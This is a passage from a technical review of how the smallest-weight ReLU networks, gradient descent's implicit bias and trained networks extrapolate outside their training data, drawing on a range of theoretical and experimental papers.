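where R f is the Radon transform and the symbol in front of it means differentiating d + 1 times as the hyperplane shifts parallel to itself. For d = 1 this is the total change of slope again. The paper calls the resulting measure, suitably extended to other functions, the R-norm.

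Only linear functions plus a constant have an R-norm of zero. So if the labels come from such a function and the training inputs do not all lie in one hyperplane, the network with the smallest weights and a free linear unit recovers the function exactly on all inputs. In d dimensions, d + 1 examples can be enough. In the previous section's example, the target was x₁ + x₂ and the training inputs were (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). The kernel regime predicts −0.053 at (0, −1), while the network with the smallest weights predicts the correct value, −1, because of its free linear unit, as in one dimension.

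If one removes the linear unit from this example, the correct function costs 2√2, and half that cost is enough for

f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 1) − 1

which fits the same three examples. No fit can be cheaper, because the label changes by 2 over the distance √2 between (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and the cost of a network is at least its steepest slope. This function happens to be right at (0, −1), but it also predicts −1 at (0, −100), where the target is −100.

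For networks without the linear unit, *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* only bounds the representational cost of a general function. Let G be the length of the function's average gradient over a very large sphere. The cost is at least the larger of the R-norm and 2G, and at most their sum. In one dimension the cost always equals the lower bound, but in two dimensions it can be higher. For example, the function |x₁| + x₂ has an R-norm of 2 and a G of 1, and its cost is 4, which is the upper bound.

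Parhi and Nowak (2020), in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, prove that problems of this kind have solutions that are networks of finite width. Such a solution follows a straight line far enough along every ray, by the argument about regions in the first section, but the theorem does not determine which line. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026) makes a similar point about classification, where a formula for the penalty does not by itself determine which function minimizes it under a finite set of constraints. Boursier and Flammarion expect that the fits with the smallest penalty will be very hard to describe in several dimensions, and none of these papers offers a counterpart to Hanin's rule for the outermost points.

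### Stability of deep networks

For deeper networks there is no comparable formula for the size of the weights needed to represent a function. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with two, three and four hidden layers on their ten points. They report, as anecdotal evidence, that each network learned one of the functions through those points that a two-layer network can represent with the smallest weights.

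*Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* examines the narrower question of how much a prediction changes when a new example replaces one of the n training examples. The paper studies networks without bias terms, inputs of length at most 1 and labels of 1 or −1. It assumes an ideal algorithm that always returns a network of smallest weight norm. The algorithm is *stable* if, with a fixed high probability, the prediction at a random test input changes by no more than some ε that shrinks like a power of 1/n.

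The main theorem gives conditions under which the whole network is stable:

- Some network of the same kind fits the data with weights that stay bounded as n grows. Specifically, the Euclidean norm of each layer's weights is at most a fixed number B.
- One layer of the trained network has a weight matrix close to rank one, which means that it passes on little more than a single number computed from its input.
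- That number is itself stable when one training example changes.

Since the network has no bias terms, the later layers can only multiply this number by one constant if it is positive and another if it is negative. The smallest-norm condition also keeps the number away from zero on the training examples. If it were tiny, the later layers would need large weights to turn it into a label of 1 or −1, and a network with a smaller norm could fit the same examples. The labels therefore determine both constants closely enough that replacing one example cannot change them much.

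To show that the low-rank layer matters, the paper constructs a three-layer network trained on two examples, (½, 0) with label 1 and (0, 1/10) with label −1. Moving the first example to (¼, 0), while keeping its label, doubles the prediction at (½, 0) from 1 to 2. The part of the network that the theorem requires to be stable does not change, because it depends only on the second coordinate.

This counterexample shows instability with two training points, but not as the training set grows. Doubling the input of a bias-free network doubles its output, so no such network can give the label 1 at both (¼, 0) and (½, 0). Once a larger training set contains both points with that label, no bias-free network can interpolate it.

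The positive theorem assumes that the early part of the network is stable, which the paper leaves unproven. Its constants are also large. With five layers, B = 2 and a second layer of rank exactly one, the theorem allows the final prediction to change by up to 4,097 times as much as the number that layer passes on.

The theorem is consistent with the results of Joshi and colleagues because the bound B rules out most noisy data. Fitting noise exactly requires larger weights as the inputs get closer together.

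A network whose predictions are stable on the training distribution is stable farther out only relative to the size of its predictions. In a bias-free ReLU network, replacing one training example changes the prediction at 100x by 100 times as much as the prediction at x, but the prediction itself is also 100 times larger. This guarantee covers only directions in which the training distribution has inputs. And it limits only how much predictions differ between training sets, so stable predictions can still be wrong.

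## Whether gradient descent finds the network with the smallest weights

The training loss alone does not penalize large weights, so minimizing it does not guarantee a fit with the smallest weights. Whether gradient descent finds such a fit depends first on the initial weights.

### How the initial weights decide which norm matters

Take a hidden unit with one-dimensional input, c·max(0, ax − b), whose fold lies at b/a. Williams and colleagues show that gradient flow keeps the quantity

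δ = c² − a² − b²

constant for each unit. As the previous section noted, rescaling the two layers against each other leaves the function unchanged, so the gradient has no component in that direction. It follows that c² and a² + b² always change at the same rate.

The value of δ determines how easily the fold moves. Training changes the unit's size at a speed proportional to a² + b² + c², but it moves the fold at a speed proportional to c² alone. If a² + b² = 100 and c² = 1, the fold responds only about 1% as strongly as the size does. A network whose first layer starts much larger than its second therefore keeps its folds almost fixed and fits the data by changing its output weights. This is the kernel regime, where the function norm applies.

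If the second layer starts much larger, the folds move freely and gather at data points where the error is large and opposite in sign to a weighted average of nearby errors. Williams and colleagues fitted a sinusoid with five values of δ, from −∞ (only the output weights train) to +∞ (only the hidden weights and biases train). As δ increased, the fit changed from a smooth curve to straight pieces with folds clustered at the data.

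Very small initial weights make δ nearly zero, so any unit that grows ends up with c² close to a² + b². If the norm includes the bias terms, this scaling minimizes a single unit's norm without changing the function it computes. But a network of units scaled this way can still have a larger total norm than it needs, so the conservation of δ does not prove that training finds the network with the smallest norm.

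The initial weights matter so much because training with the squared loss can stop at finite weights. Vardi explains that in classification with the logistic loss, the weights instead grow forever. In ReLU networks without bias terms, once the loss is small enough, the direction of the weights tends to one that satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest norm at a given margin, whatever the initial weights were. Those conditions do not guarantee even a local minimum. Convergence can also be extremely slow. For a linear classifier, the distance to the limiting direction generally shrinks like 1/log T after T steps.

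### A single ReLU neuron

Even one neuron, max(0, w·x), can miss the smallest weights under squared loss. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, prove this with three training examples:

| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, γ, γ) | 0 |

The weights (5, −1, s) fit all three for every s ≤ 0 and every γ ≥ 0, and the smallest solution has s = 0. Gradient flow from zero weights reaches this solution when γ = 0. It stops at an s between −0.045 and −0.035 when γ = 1, and between −0.22 and −0.2 when γ = 5.

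The third example causes the difference. Early in training, fitting the two large labels raises the second weight above zero, so the neuron's output on the third example is positive when it should be zero. Correcting this error lowers the second and third weights together. As the second weight keeps falling towards −1, the neuron becomes inactive on the third example. The third weight then receives no more gradient and keeps its negative value.

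Suppose training always minimised some function R of the weights among the solutions. The same solutions (5, −1, s) are available for every γ, but training reaches different ones, so R must have the same value at all of them. Rotating the inputs rotates the learned weights, and multiplying the labels by a positive number multiplies the weights by that number. Vardi and Shamir use these symmetries to show that R has the same value at all weight vectors of equal length, and then at all lengths. R is therefore constant except possibly at zero, so it cannot explain why training reaches one solution rather than another. This rules out every function of the weights alone, but a rule that also depends on the data is still possible.

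Approximate rules are still possible. Let w* be the solution closest to the start. Because the ReLU never decreases, the error on each example and the difference between w·x and w*·x never have opposite signs. Gradient flow therefore never increases the distance between w and w*. By the triangle inequality, if training reaches zero loss, the final w is at most twice as far from the start as w* is.

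In the counterexample, the excess is far below this bound. With γ = 5, the norm of the trained weights is less than 0.1% above the minimum. But extrapolation can magnify the difference. At the input (0, 0, −100), the minimum-norm solution predicts 0, while the trained neuron predicts between 20 and 22.

A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small positive constant instead of setting them to zero, removes the problem for a single neuron. Each label then fixes the exact value of w·x, so fitting the data means solving linear equations. Every gradient step still lies in the span of the inputs, and Vardi and Shamir prove that whenever training reaches zero loss, it reaches the solution closest to the starting weights. In the counterexample with γ > 0, a label of 0 now requires w·x = 0, so the only solution is (5, −1, 1), which has slightly larger weights than the ReLU neuron.

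Vardi and Shamir also add a trainable output weight v, which gives the smallest possible two-layer network. If R exists here, it can only favor balanced weights, meaning that v equals the length of w. This result rests partly on simulations in which they ran gradient descent from initial output weights between 1 and 0.00001 and reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁵ each time. They assumed that the pattern continues as the initial weight shrinks to zero.

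### Perpendicular training inputs

The counterexample depends on interactions between examples. When all the training inputs are perpendicular to one another, correcting the error on one example does not directly affect the others. For this case, Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022) prove in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* that a two-layer ReLU network with enough hidden units and balanced initial weights reaches the smallest weight norm in the limit as its initial weights shrink towards zero.

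While the weights are still tiny, the hidden units turn towards a few directions without growing much. One group of units then grows until it fits all the positive labels, or all the negative ones, depending on which pull harder. After a long plateau in the loss, a second group fits the rest. If the inputs have length 1, the final network computes

f(x) = max(0, p·x) − max(0, q·x)

where p is the sum of the positively labelled inputs, each multiplied by its label, and q is the corresponding sum for the negative labels with their signs reversed. This formula gives the prediction at every input, however distant. At the exact opposite of any training input, for example, the network predicts 0.

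In one experiment, Boursier and colleagues trained 60 hidden units on the one-dimensional inputs −0.5 and 2 with labels −1 and 1. Appending a 1 for the bias gives (−0.5, 1) and (2, 1), which are perpendicular. The network learned a function with two folds instead of a straight line. Applying their theory to these two points gives

f(x) = max(0, 0.4x + 0.2) − max(0, 0.8 − 0.4x)

This function has slope 0.8 between the points and 0.4 outside them. At x = 10 it predicts 4.2, whereas the straight line through the data predicts 7.4. So even without weight decay, the network flattens outside the data, as the smallest-weight fit without a free linear unit does.

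The theorem requires a very wide network. At initialization, at least one hidden unit with a positive output weight must be active on all the positively labelled inputs, and at least one with a negative output weight must be active on all the negatively labelled ones. When the inputs are perpendicular to one another, a random unit is active on each with probability ½, independently of the others. With 20 positive examples and random output signs, about one unit in two million meets the first condition.

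*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) studies narrower networks. It cites earlier work showing that, with high probability, training does not find the smallest-norm network when the width is below roughly 2ⁿ for n examples. But a width that grows only like log n is enough to fit the data. In this case, the units reach a noticeable size one at a time. Each unit turns towards the unfitted examples on which it is active and whose labels match its output sign, and it grows faster when their combined pull is larger. The first unit to reach a noticeable size fits all its examples at once and then stops, while the others turn towards the remaining examples. In a run with 6 units and 64 examples, the loss dropped at the times this theory predicted.

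As the initial weights shrink to zero, the trained network's norm stays within a constant factor of the smallest possible. For labels of 1 and −1, Town and colleagues bound the squared norm by five times the minimum, with high probability for large datasets and widths that do not grow too fast. A rough calculation shows why the factor stays constant. Suppose k examples have the same sign and each new unit fits half of those that remain. The units' contributions to the squared norm are then proportional to √(k/2), √(k/4) and so on, which add up to about 2.4√k, compared with √k for a single unit that fits all k examples.

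Two networks that fit the same data can make very different predictions even if their norms differ only by a constant factor. Suppose that two perpendicular inputs u and v of length 1 have labels 1 and 2. One shared unit computes max(0, (u + 2v)·x), while two separate units compute max(0, u·x) + max(0, 2v·x). Both networks fit the data, and their norms are 2.24 and 3. At the input 200u − 100v, the shared unit predicts 0 and the separate units predict 200.

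### Random inputs in many dimensions

Exactly perpendicular inputs are rare, but random inputs in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Lai and colleagues analyse gradient descent on such inputs for one ReLU neuron, and for a pair of neurons with output weights fixed at 1 and −1. They assume small initial weights that make every neuron active on every training example. A single neuron with output weight 1 cannot produce negative outputs, so its best output for a negative label is zero.

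Let ‖λ‖₁ be the sum of the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix, which equals the average squared length of an input. Lai and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the distance between the trained weights and the smallest weights that minimise the loss is of order

√(n/‖λ‖₁)

for n examples with labels of similar size. For 100 examples in a million dimensions, each with variance 1, this is √(100/1,000,000) = 0.01, up to constants that the theorem leaves unspecified. For one neuron, the n in this formula is more precisely the number of negative labels, and training reaches the smallest weights exactly if there are none.

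The gap arises because some examples stop affecting training. In the first step, each example moves the weights along its own input, in proportion to its label. This raises the neuron's output on the positive examples and makes the neuron inactive on the negative ones. In so many dimensions, the examples interact too weakly to reverse this. The negative examples therefore contribute no further gradient, and the rest of training is linear regression on the positive examples. With two neurons, one fits the positive labels and the other fits the negative labels in the same way.

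The first step also adds a term to the weights that later steps never change. Suppose the inputs are exactly perpendicular with squared length L, the weights start near zero, and the step size is 1/(2L). After one step, the weights of a single neuron contain the term −(|y|/2L)x for each input x with a negative label y. The smallest-weight solution does not contain this term. Both solutions output 0 at x. At −x, the smallest-weight solution still predicts 0, but the trained neuron predicts |y|/2. At −100x, the trained neuron predicts 50|y|.

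A gap of 0.01 can be large relative to the weights, because the weights themselves are small. With 50 labels of 1, 50 labels of −1 and L equal to a million, the smallest solution has length 0.0071 and the trained weights differ from it by 0.0035. Adding dimensions shrinks both numbers at the same rate, so the difference stays at half the length of the smallest solution.

In this example, the finite step size causes the whole gap. Under gradient flow, the neuron becomes inactive on a negative example as soon as its output there reaches zero, so no excess builds up. This is consistent with Boursier and colleagues' exact result for gradient flow. Lai and colleagues' theorem requires a step size of at least a constant multiple of 1/‖λ‖₁.

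The assumption about initial activity also matters. In simulations by Lai and colleagues, a single neuron that started inactive on a positive example stayed inactive on it, and training ended without fitting that example. Their extension to more than two neurons requires groups of neurons that start active on separate sets of examples, which random initialisation does not provide.

### Directions in which the data do not vary

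Lai and colleagues note that gradient descent never changes the part of a hidden unit's weights that is perpendicular to the span of the training inputs, just as in linear regression. The same is true of the first layer of a deeper network, whatever the later layers do.

For example, suppose every training input has the form (x₁, 0) with x₁ positive, and its label is x₁. The unit max(0, x₁ + εx₂) fits these data for every ε, and training leaves ε at its initial value because x₂ is always 0. At the input (1, 1000), the network predicts 11 if ε = 0.01 and 0 if ε = −0.01. The smallest-weight version of this unit has ε = 0 and predicts 1. If the initial ε is 100 times smaller, the same error occurs at an x₂ 100 times larger. A pixel that is black in every training image has the same effect, because its first-layer weights stay at their random initial values.

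The positive theorems above remove this problem by assumption. Boursier and colleagues let the initial weights shrink to zero, and Lai and colleagues start them inside the span of the data.

Weight decay can also remove the part of the initial weights perpendicular to the training inputs. If training adds (μ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, each gradient step with learning rate η multiplies this part by 1 − ημ. With η = 0.1 and μ = 0.0005, about 61% of it remains after 10,000 steps and 0.7% after 100,000, so a short run with ordinary weight decay can leave most of it. Real inputs usually vary at least slightly in every direction, but in directions where they vary very little, the gradients are small and the initial weights can persist for a long time.

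### Weight decay and the choice of optimiser

With weight decay, more is known about which networks minimise the training objective, but there is still no guarantee that training reaches them. In *Minimum norm interpolation by perceptra*, Park, Pelakh and Wojtowytsch (2023) study two-layer ReLU networks that minimise the squared loss plus a weight penalty. They prove that, as the data and width grow and the penalty shrinks slowly enough, these networks approach functions of smallest weight norm among those that match the target on the data distribution. The result holds on every bounded region, including parts without data, but gives no rate of convergence in those parts.

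Park and colleagues compared trained networks with known smallest-norm functions. In one dimension, they trained networks with 200 hidden units to fit |x| at 15 points between 1 and 2 and at their mirror images. Every smallest-norm fit is convex and matches |x| outside the gap from −1 to 1. Inside the gap, it can lie anywhere between |x| and 1. The researchers tried gradient descent with and without momentum, Adam (which adapts the step size for each weight) and L-BFGS (which estimates the curvature of the loss). They combined each optimiser with three sizes of initial weights and three strengths of weight decay.

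With small initial weights and no weight decay, all the optimisers found nearly convex functions close to |x|. With initial weights ten times larger, the fits were often not convex and so did not have the smallest norm. Weight decay made these fits more convex but raised the final loss from about zero to 0.0002 or 0.001, depending on the strength of the decay. The size of the initial weights and the weight decay affected the fits far more than the choice of optimiser did.

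These runs test predictions in a gap with data on both sides. They provide less evidence about predictions beyond the outermost points, where all the smallest-norm fits to these data agree.

Park and colleagues also used 3, 15 and 31 input dimensions, with a target that equals 1 at the origin and 0 outside the unit ball. Theory gives a unique smallest-norm function among those that depend only on distance from the origin. Plain gradient methods and Adam all produced profiles similar to this function's when averaged over directions. The comparison is somewhat loose because Park and colleagues stretched the theoretical curve by a factor chosen to match each result, and averaging hides differences between directions.

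Adam did not find the smallest weights. In 31 dimensions, the weight penalty of the network it trained reached about 1,600, roughly ten times that of the other optimisers, and the network's predictions varied more between directions at the same distance. Adding weight decay did not noticeably reduce this variation. So a network can have nearly the right average shape without having small weights. One possible reason for Adam's larger weights is that, unlike gradient flow, it does not preserve the balance between layers, and an unbalanced unit has a larger norm than necessary.

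The argument about the span of the data also fails for Adam. In the first section's linear regression example, with input (1, 2) and label 5, gradient descent from zero reaches the weights (1, 2). Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by that coordinate's own typical size, so both weights move equally and end near (1.67, 1.67). At the perpendicular input (2, −1), the gradient descent solution predicts 0 and the Adam solution predicts about 1.67.

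### Estimating the penalty from a trained network

For most practical networks, nobody knows the smallest-norm function, so this kind of comparison is impossible. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to infer a penalty from the trained weights. If the weights minimise the loss plus some penalty, the two gradients must cancel. The paper chooses a family of penalties, such as multiples of the squared weight norm, and finds the one whose gradient best cancels the loss gradient. It also measures how much of the loss gradient this penalty explains.

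The method works in test cases where the true penalty is known. In deep ReLU networks trained with explicit penalties on the absolute and squared weights, it accurately recovered penalties of intermediate strength, though very weak and very strong penalties were harder to identify. In linear regression, it recovered the quadratic penalty that is theoretically equivalent to stopping gradient descent early.

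Rudoler and colleagues applied this method to image classifiers trained with dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training. They trained networks of several widths and depths on handwritten digits, with ten random seeds for each setting. A penalty on the squared weight norm explained only a small part of the loss gradient. Networks retrained with the fitted penalty instead of dropout did not match the test performance of the originals. The squared weight norm is therefore a poor summary of what dropout does in these networks.

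This reveals little about which interpolant plain gradient descent selects. At any exact interpolant the gradient of the squared loss is zero, so the method estimates a penalty of zero whether or not the weights are the smallest possible. Rudoler and colleagues also recovered a known effect of finite step size by comparing individual training steps with gradient flow. But gradient flow is itself biased toward some interpolants, and a comparison with gradient flow cannot detect that bias.

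## What trained networks do outside their data

The theorems above assume an infinitely wide network or one that reaches the smallest possible weights, and ordinary training guarantees neither. In experiments on finite ReLU networks with a few input variables, predictions nearly always become close to linear outside the data. The experiments provide much less evidence about which line the predictions approach. When the inputs are images or text, predictions often move towards a constant instead.

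### How straight the predictions are

Xu and colleagues trained ReLU networks on quadratic functions, sums of cosines, sums of square roots and the L1 norm, with 1, 2 or 8 inputs and 20,000 training examples. The networks had two or four layers and 64, 128 or 512 units per layer. Some used PyTorch's default initial weights, and others used the initial weights that NTK theory assumes. Training used Adam or stochastic gradient descent, learning rates from 0.001 to 0.05, batches of 32 to 128 examples and a very small weight decay.

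For each of more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and settings, they chose 5,000 random directions. Along each direction, they recorded about 100 evenly spaced predictions, from the edge of the training region to a distance of ten times the training range beyond it. They fitted a straight line to these predictions and computed R², the share of their variance that the line explains. The paper's main text reports that R² was always above 0.99, but its appendix reports more carefully that this was true of over 96% of results.

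A prediction can have an R² of 0.99 without being linear. If the training data lie between −1 and 1, the test covers the range from 1 to 11. A straight-line fit over that range has an R² of 0.98 for √x and 0.955 for x². It still reaches 0.990 for a prediction whose slope rises from 1 to 1.5 halfway along. The networks' predictions were therefore close to straight, but they may not have reached their final slope.

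The formula in the appendix leaves out bias terms, but the trained networks must have had them. Without them, a network is exactly linear along every ray from the origin, so every R² would have been 1.

### Targets and activation functions

Xu and colleagues trained networks on inputs between −1 and 1, or between −0.5 and 0.5, and tested them on ranges as wide as −10 to 10. The networks succeeded on linear targets, and on the L1 norm with suitable settings, but failed on the other functions.

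Xu and colleagues report percentage errors, which exaggerate the failure on cosines because a cosine repeatedly crosses zero, and even a small error is a huge percentage of a value near zero. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) reports squared errors instead and finds a similar pattern on polynomials, where its ReLU networks extrapolated those of degree 1 with much smaller errors than those of degree 2 or 3.

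Xu and colleagues also replaced the ReLU with other activation functions, and found that networks extrapolated well when the activation resembled the target:

- Networks with tanh units extrapolated a sum of tanh functions but not the other targets, and only if the training range was wide enough. The training inputs ran from −100 to 100 and the test inputs from −200 to 200. Beyond 5, tanh is within 0.0001 of its limit, so these networks only had to continue a plateau that the data already showed.
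- Networks with cosine units extrapolated cosines in one or two dimensions. They were hard to train, so the results include only those that fitted the training data reasonably well.
- Two-layer networks with squaring units extrapolated quadratics, but four-layer ones did not. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the higher powers that extra layers introduce. Three squarings in a row can produce terms up to x⁸.

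A bounded activation can reduce extrapolation error even when its shape doesn't match the target. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) trained three small networks on two years of soil settlement, which follows an exponential curve, and tested them up to year ten. All three fitted the training data to within about 2 to 3 mm. Beyond that data, the typical error was 104 mm for the ReLU network, whose predictions kept growing in a straight line, and 32 mm for the tanh and sigmoid networks, whose predictions levelled off too early.

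A network can have a low error outside its training data without having learned the underlying behaviour. In *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026) trained networks with tanh or GELU units (GELU is a smooth relative of the ReLU) on data from one side of a physical phase transition. In all five systems, the networks failed to predict the structure on the other side, while polynomial regression and Gaussian processes predicted it. Yet in one system, a fluid heated from below, the network had the lowest error of any method. Before the transition, the fluid's temperature falls in a straight line from bottom to top, however strong the heating. Continuing that line misses the onset of convection, but the error stays limited because the temperatures are bounded.

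### Which line the network follows

R² measures how closely a straight line fits a function, regardless of the line's slope. In the three-point example, the minimum-norm and spline fits had final slopes between 0.795 and 1.5, and all of them would have an R² of almost exactly 1. The tests by Xu and colleagues therefore support their theorem's claim about linearity but don't show that the network learned the function of smallest norm. Showing that would require comparing each measured slope with the slope that kernel regression gives for the same data.

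Ziomek and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two layers of 128 hidden units on a sinusoid, a line and a parabola. The networks typically continued the trend at the edge of the data. The smallest-weight fit with a free linear unit does the same, and the kernel fit nearly does when the trend is linear and the data reach far from the origin. Plots of trained networks are therefore weak evidence for one norm over the other.

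More direct comparisons suggest that many ordinary networks do not behave like regression with their initial kernel. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) studies a network that predicts the critical temperatures of materials. In one comparison, the network's error was 2.11 kelvin, compared with 2.24 kelvin for regression with its kernel after training and 21.7 kelvin for regression with its kernel at initialisation. Training had changed the kernel a great deal, so minimising the initial kernel's function norm could not have produced the function this network learned.

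Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, likewise conclude that the equivalence with kernel regression does not hold well in practice. When they added a layer, the error of their networks changed differently from that of the corresponding kernel regression. They also found that the NTK gave nearly the same errors as a kernel that ignores the training of the hidden layers. This second result is weaker evidence about networks because it compares two kernels. It also may not hold for distant inputs, where the two kinds of kernel gave clearly different predictions in the three-point example.

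### Drift towards the best constant guess

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues report instead that predictions often approach the best constant guess as inputs become less like the training data. The best constant guess is the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. This is the average label for squared error and the frequency of each class in the training set for cross-entropy. For a network trained with a Gaussian likelihood to predict a mean and a spread, it is the overall mean and spread of the labels.

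Kang and colleagues tested all three losses on eight datasets. The shifted inputs included corrupted photographs, sketches and artistic renditions of familiar objects, skin images from other countries, blurred faces, and product reviews by new customers. They used convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text.

Kang and colleagues measured the size of a shift by training a simple classifier to tell the shifted inputs from the training inputs. The classifier's average confidence gives a score from 0.5, when the two sets look the same, to 1, when it separates them perfectly. As this score rose, the network's predictions moved closer to the best constant guess, and the trend was fairly consistent across losses and types of data. The result for product reviews is less convincing because they kept only the shifted reviews that the network misclassified. Networks tend to be less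 confident about examples they get wrong, so this selection could produce part of the trend by itself.

In Kang and colleagues' explanation, each layer's output on training inputs lies mostly in the few directions that the next layer's weights amplify. On shifted inputs, more of it lies outside those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the final output depends mostly on the bias terms. When they replaced the signal at a late layer with zero, the remaining output was close to the best constant guess. The networks trained with a Gaussian likelihood also predicted a larger spread on shifted inputs, so not all of their outputs were shrinking towards zero.

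Their theory covers part of this account. For deep ReLU classifiers without bias terms, they argue that gradient flow tends towards small weights, which makes each layer's weight matrix almost rank one, so any part of the signal outside a single direction nearly disappears. If a bias term is added at the output, it is proportional to the sum of the labels (1 or −1) of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It matches the best constant guess only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

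Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. When they altered handwritten digits to fool a classifier, the internal signals grew and the predictions moved away from the constant. Blurring face images moved age predictions toward the constant, but adding impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels, moved them away from it. The network predicted higher ages for noisier images, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

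### Whether the two findings conflict

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Xu and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1, 2 or 8 numbers | Images and text |
| Shift | Outwards along rays from the origin | Noise, blur, rotation, new styles and sources |
| Layers | 2 or 4 | 4 to 50 |
| Loss | Squared error | Cross-entropy, squared error, Gaussian likelihood |
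| Normalisation layers | None | With and without |

Depth, loss function and normalisation cannot explain the disagreement. Both studies include four-layer networks, which were the smallest that Kang and colleagues analysed and the deepest that Xu and colleagues used. Both also use squared error, yet predictions tend towards a constant in Kang and colleagues' study and a sloping line in Xu and colleagues'. Kang and colleagues found similar trends on handwritten digits and CIFAR10 with and without normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. The kind of shift and the number of input dimensions remain as possible explanations.

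Changing an image's style or adding noise mostly changes the direction of the input vector. The vector's length cannot grow much because pixel values have a maximum. The vector for an all-white image is only twice as long as the one for a uniform mid-grey image. Xu and colleagues kept the direction fixed and increased the length up to about elevenfold. A network can give nearly the same output in many new directions and still become linear along each of them.

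The kernel regime has a case in which both things happen. The following calculation is new here. Suppose a very wide two-layer ReLU network without bias terms starts at zero output and learns n mutually perpendicular examples of length R. Take a new input of length L that is perpendicular to all of them. Its kernel value with each training example is LR/π, so it is equally similar to all of them, and the kernel formula reduces to

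f(x) = (L/R) · ȳ · n/(n + 2π − 1)

where ȳ is the average label. With 100 examples and L = R, the network predicts 0.95ȳ in every such direction, which is almost the best constant guess for squared error. At ten times the length it predicts 9.5ȳ. The same network therefore drifts towards the average label when the direction changes and grows without limit when the length does.

This case is more realistic in high dimensions. A random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR10 image typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given direction, so the two are almost perpendicular. In 8 dimensions the typical cosine is about 0.35. Real images share a lot of structure and are far from random, so the calculation shows only that the two findings are compatible. Ziomek and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that in very high dimensions the kernel is nearly constant for inputs of moderate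 length.

This mechanism also differs from the one Kang and colleagues measured. In the kernel calculation, the prediction approaches the average because the new input resembles every training example equally, not because anything shrinks inside the network. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) derives a similar result for transformers that read a table of training examples along with each new query. Under its assumptions, the network weights the examples the same way for all very distant queries, so they all receive the same prediction. The paper describes this as the limit of a trend, not as an observation from a particular experiment.

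A network can also fail on unfamiliar inputs without its outputs approaching any clear constant. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) took a network trained on handwritten digits and tested it on printed ones. It recognised seven of the ten digits fairly well and the others poorly. The paper attributes the errors to the gradients at unfamiliar inputs, which overlap little with those at the training examples, so training corrects the predictions there only weakly or in conflicting ways. A weak correction leaves the output near its value before training, which need not be the best constant guess.

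Direction and length also explain the contrast with Hein and colleagues, who proved that ReLU classifiers become extremely confident far from the data. If a bias-free, two-class classifier's outputs for an unfamiliar image differ by only 0.2, it assigns the likelier class a probability of 55%. Multiplying every pixel by 20 also multiplies the difference by 20, which raises the probability to 98%.

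### Representation and training

Rocha and colleagues argue that what a network can represent determines whether it extrapolates correctly. They give two conditions. The network must be able to compute the target function exactly, which for a ReLU network means that the target must be piecewise linear. The training data must also be enough to identify the target among the functions the network can compute, so every corner of the target must lie inside the training range. For example, a ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but it will not learn all fifty from data that cover only three.

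Their positive example is |x|. They report that a ReLU network trained on an interval around the corner continues the function with almost no error. For x², they trained networks of 64 units on the range from −3 to 3 and found a different failure for each activation:

- The ReLU network continued roughly along the tangent at the edge, 6x − 9. At x = 6 this line gives 27, while the true value is 36.
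- The sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The true function is 9 at the edge of the data and keeps rising.
- The GELU network ended in lines with slopes of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At 200 and −200 it predicted about 1,100 and 1,180, instead of 40,000.

GELU networks fitted to x² usually diverge on both sides of the data, even though a single GELU unit grows in one direction and goes to zero in the other. Fitting x² normally requires both units that grow to the left and units that grow to the right, and each group produces a line on its own side. Of 15 networks with between 4 and 128 units, 14 diverged on both sides. The other network had only units that grow to the right, and it flattened on the left. It also fitted the data worst among the networks of its width.

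These measurements support the negative half of the argument, that a network whose output becomes linear far from its training data will eventually fail to follow a curved target. More data, more units or a better optimiser can only make it fail farther from the data.

The positive half is too strong, because the two conditions do not guarantee the right line. The target x, with training data at every point between −1 and 1, meets both conditions. But earlier sections showed that minimizing the function norm does not select the straight line, and neither does minimizing the weights in a network without a free linear unit. Rocha and colleagues assume that the network's last linear piece inside the data continues outwards unchanged, but that depends on where the folds are after training and how strong they are.

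Training also influenced the measured slopes. The target x² and the range from −3 to 3 are both symmetric, but the GELU network's final slopes differ in size by 0.43 and the sigmoid network's plateaus by about 3. The architecture allows equal slopes and equal plateaus, so it cannot explain these differences.

Within the range of the training data, Rocha and colleagues found a similar gap between what a network can represent and what it learns in training. They trained 24 ReLU networks on x² and compared each network's largest error with the smallest possible for the number of linear pieces it used. The trained networks' errors were 1.3 to 14.9 times as large.

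The four-layer networks with squaring units are another counterexample. Since (z + 1)² − (z − 1)² = 4z, a layer of squaring units with bias terms can pass a number on unchanged. A four-layer network can therefore represent any quadratic exactly, yet Xu and colleagues found that such networks did not extrapolate quadratics. The extra layers enlarged the set of functions that fit the data, and training produced a wrong one.

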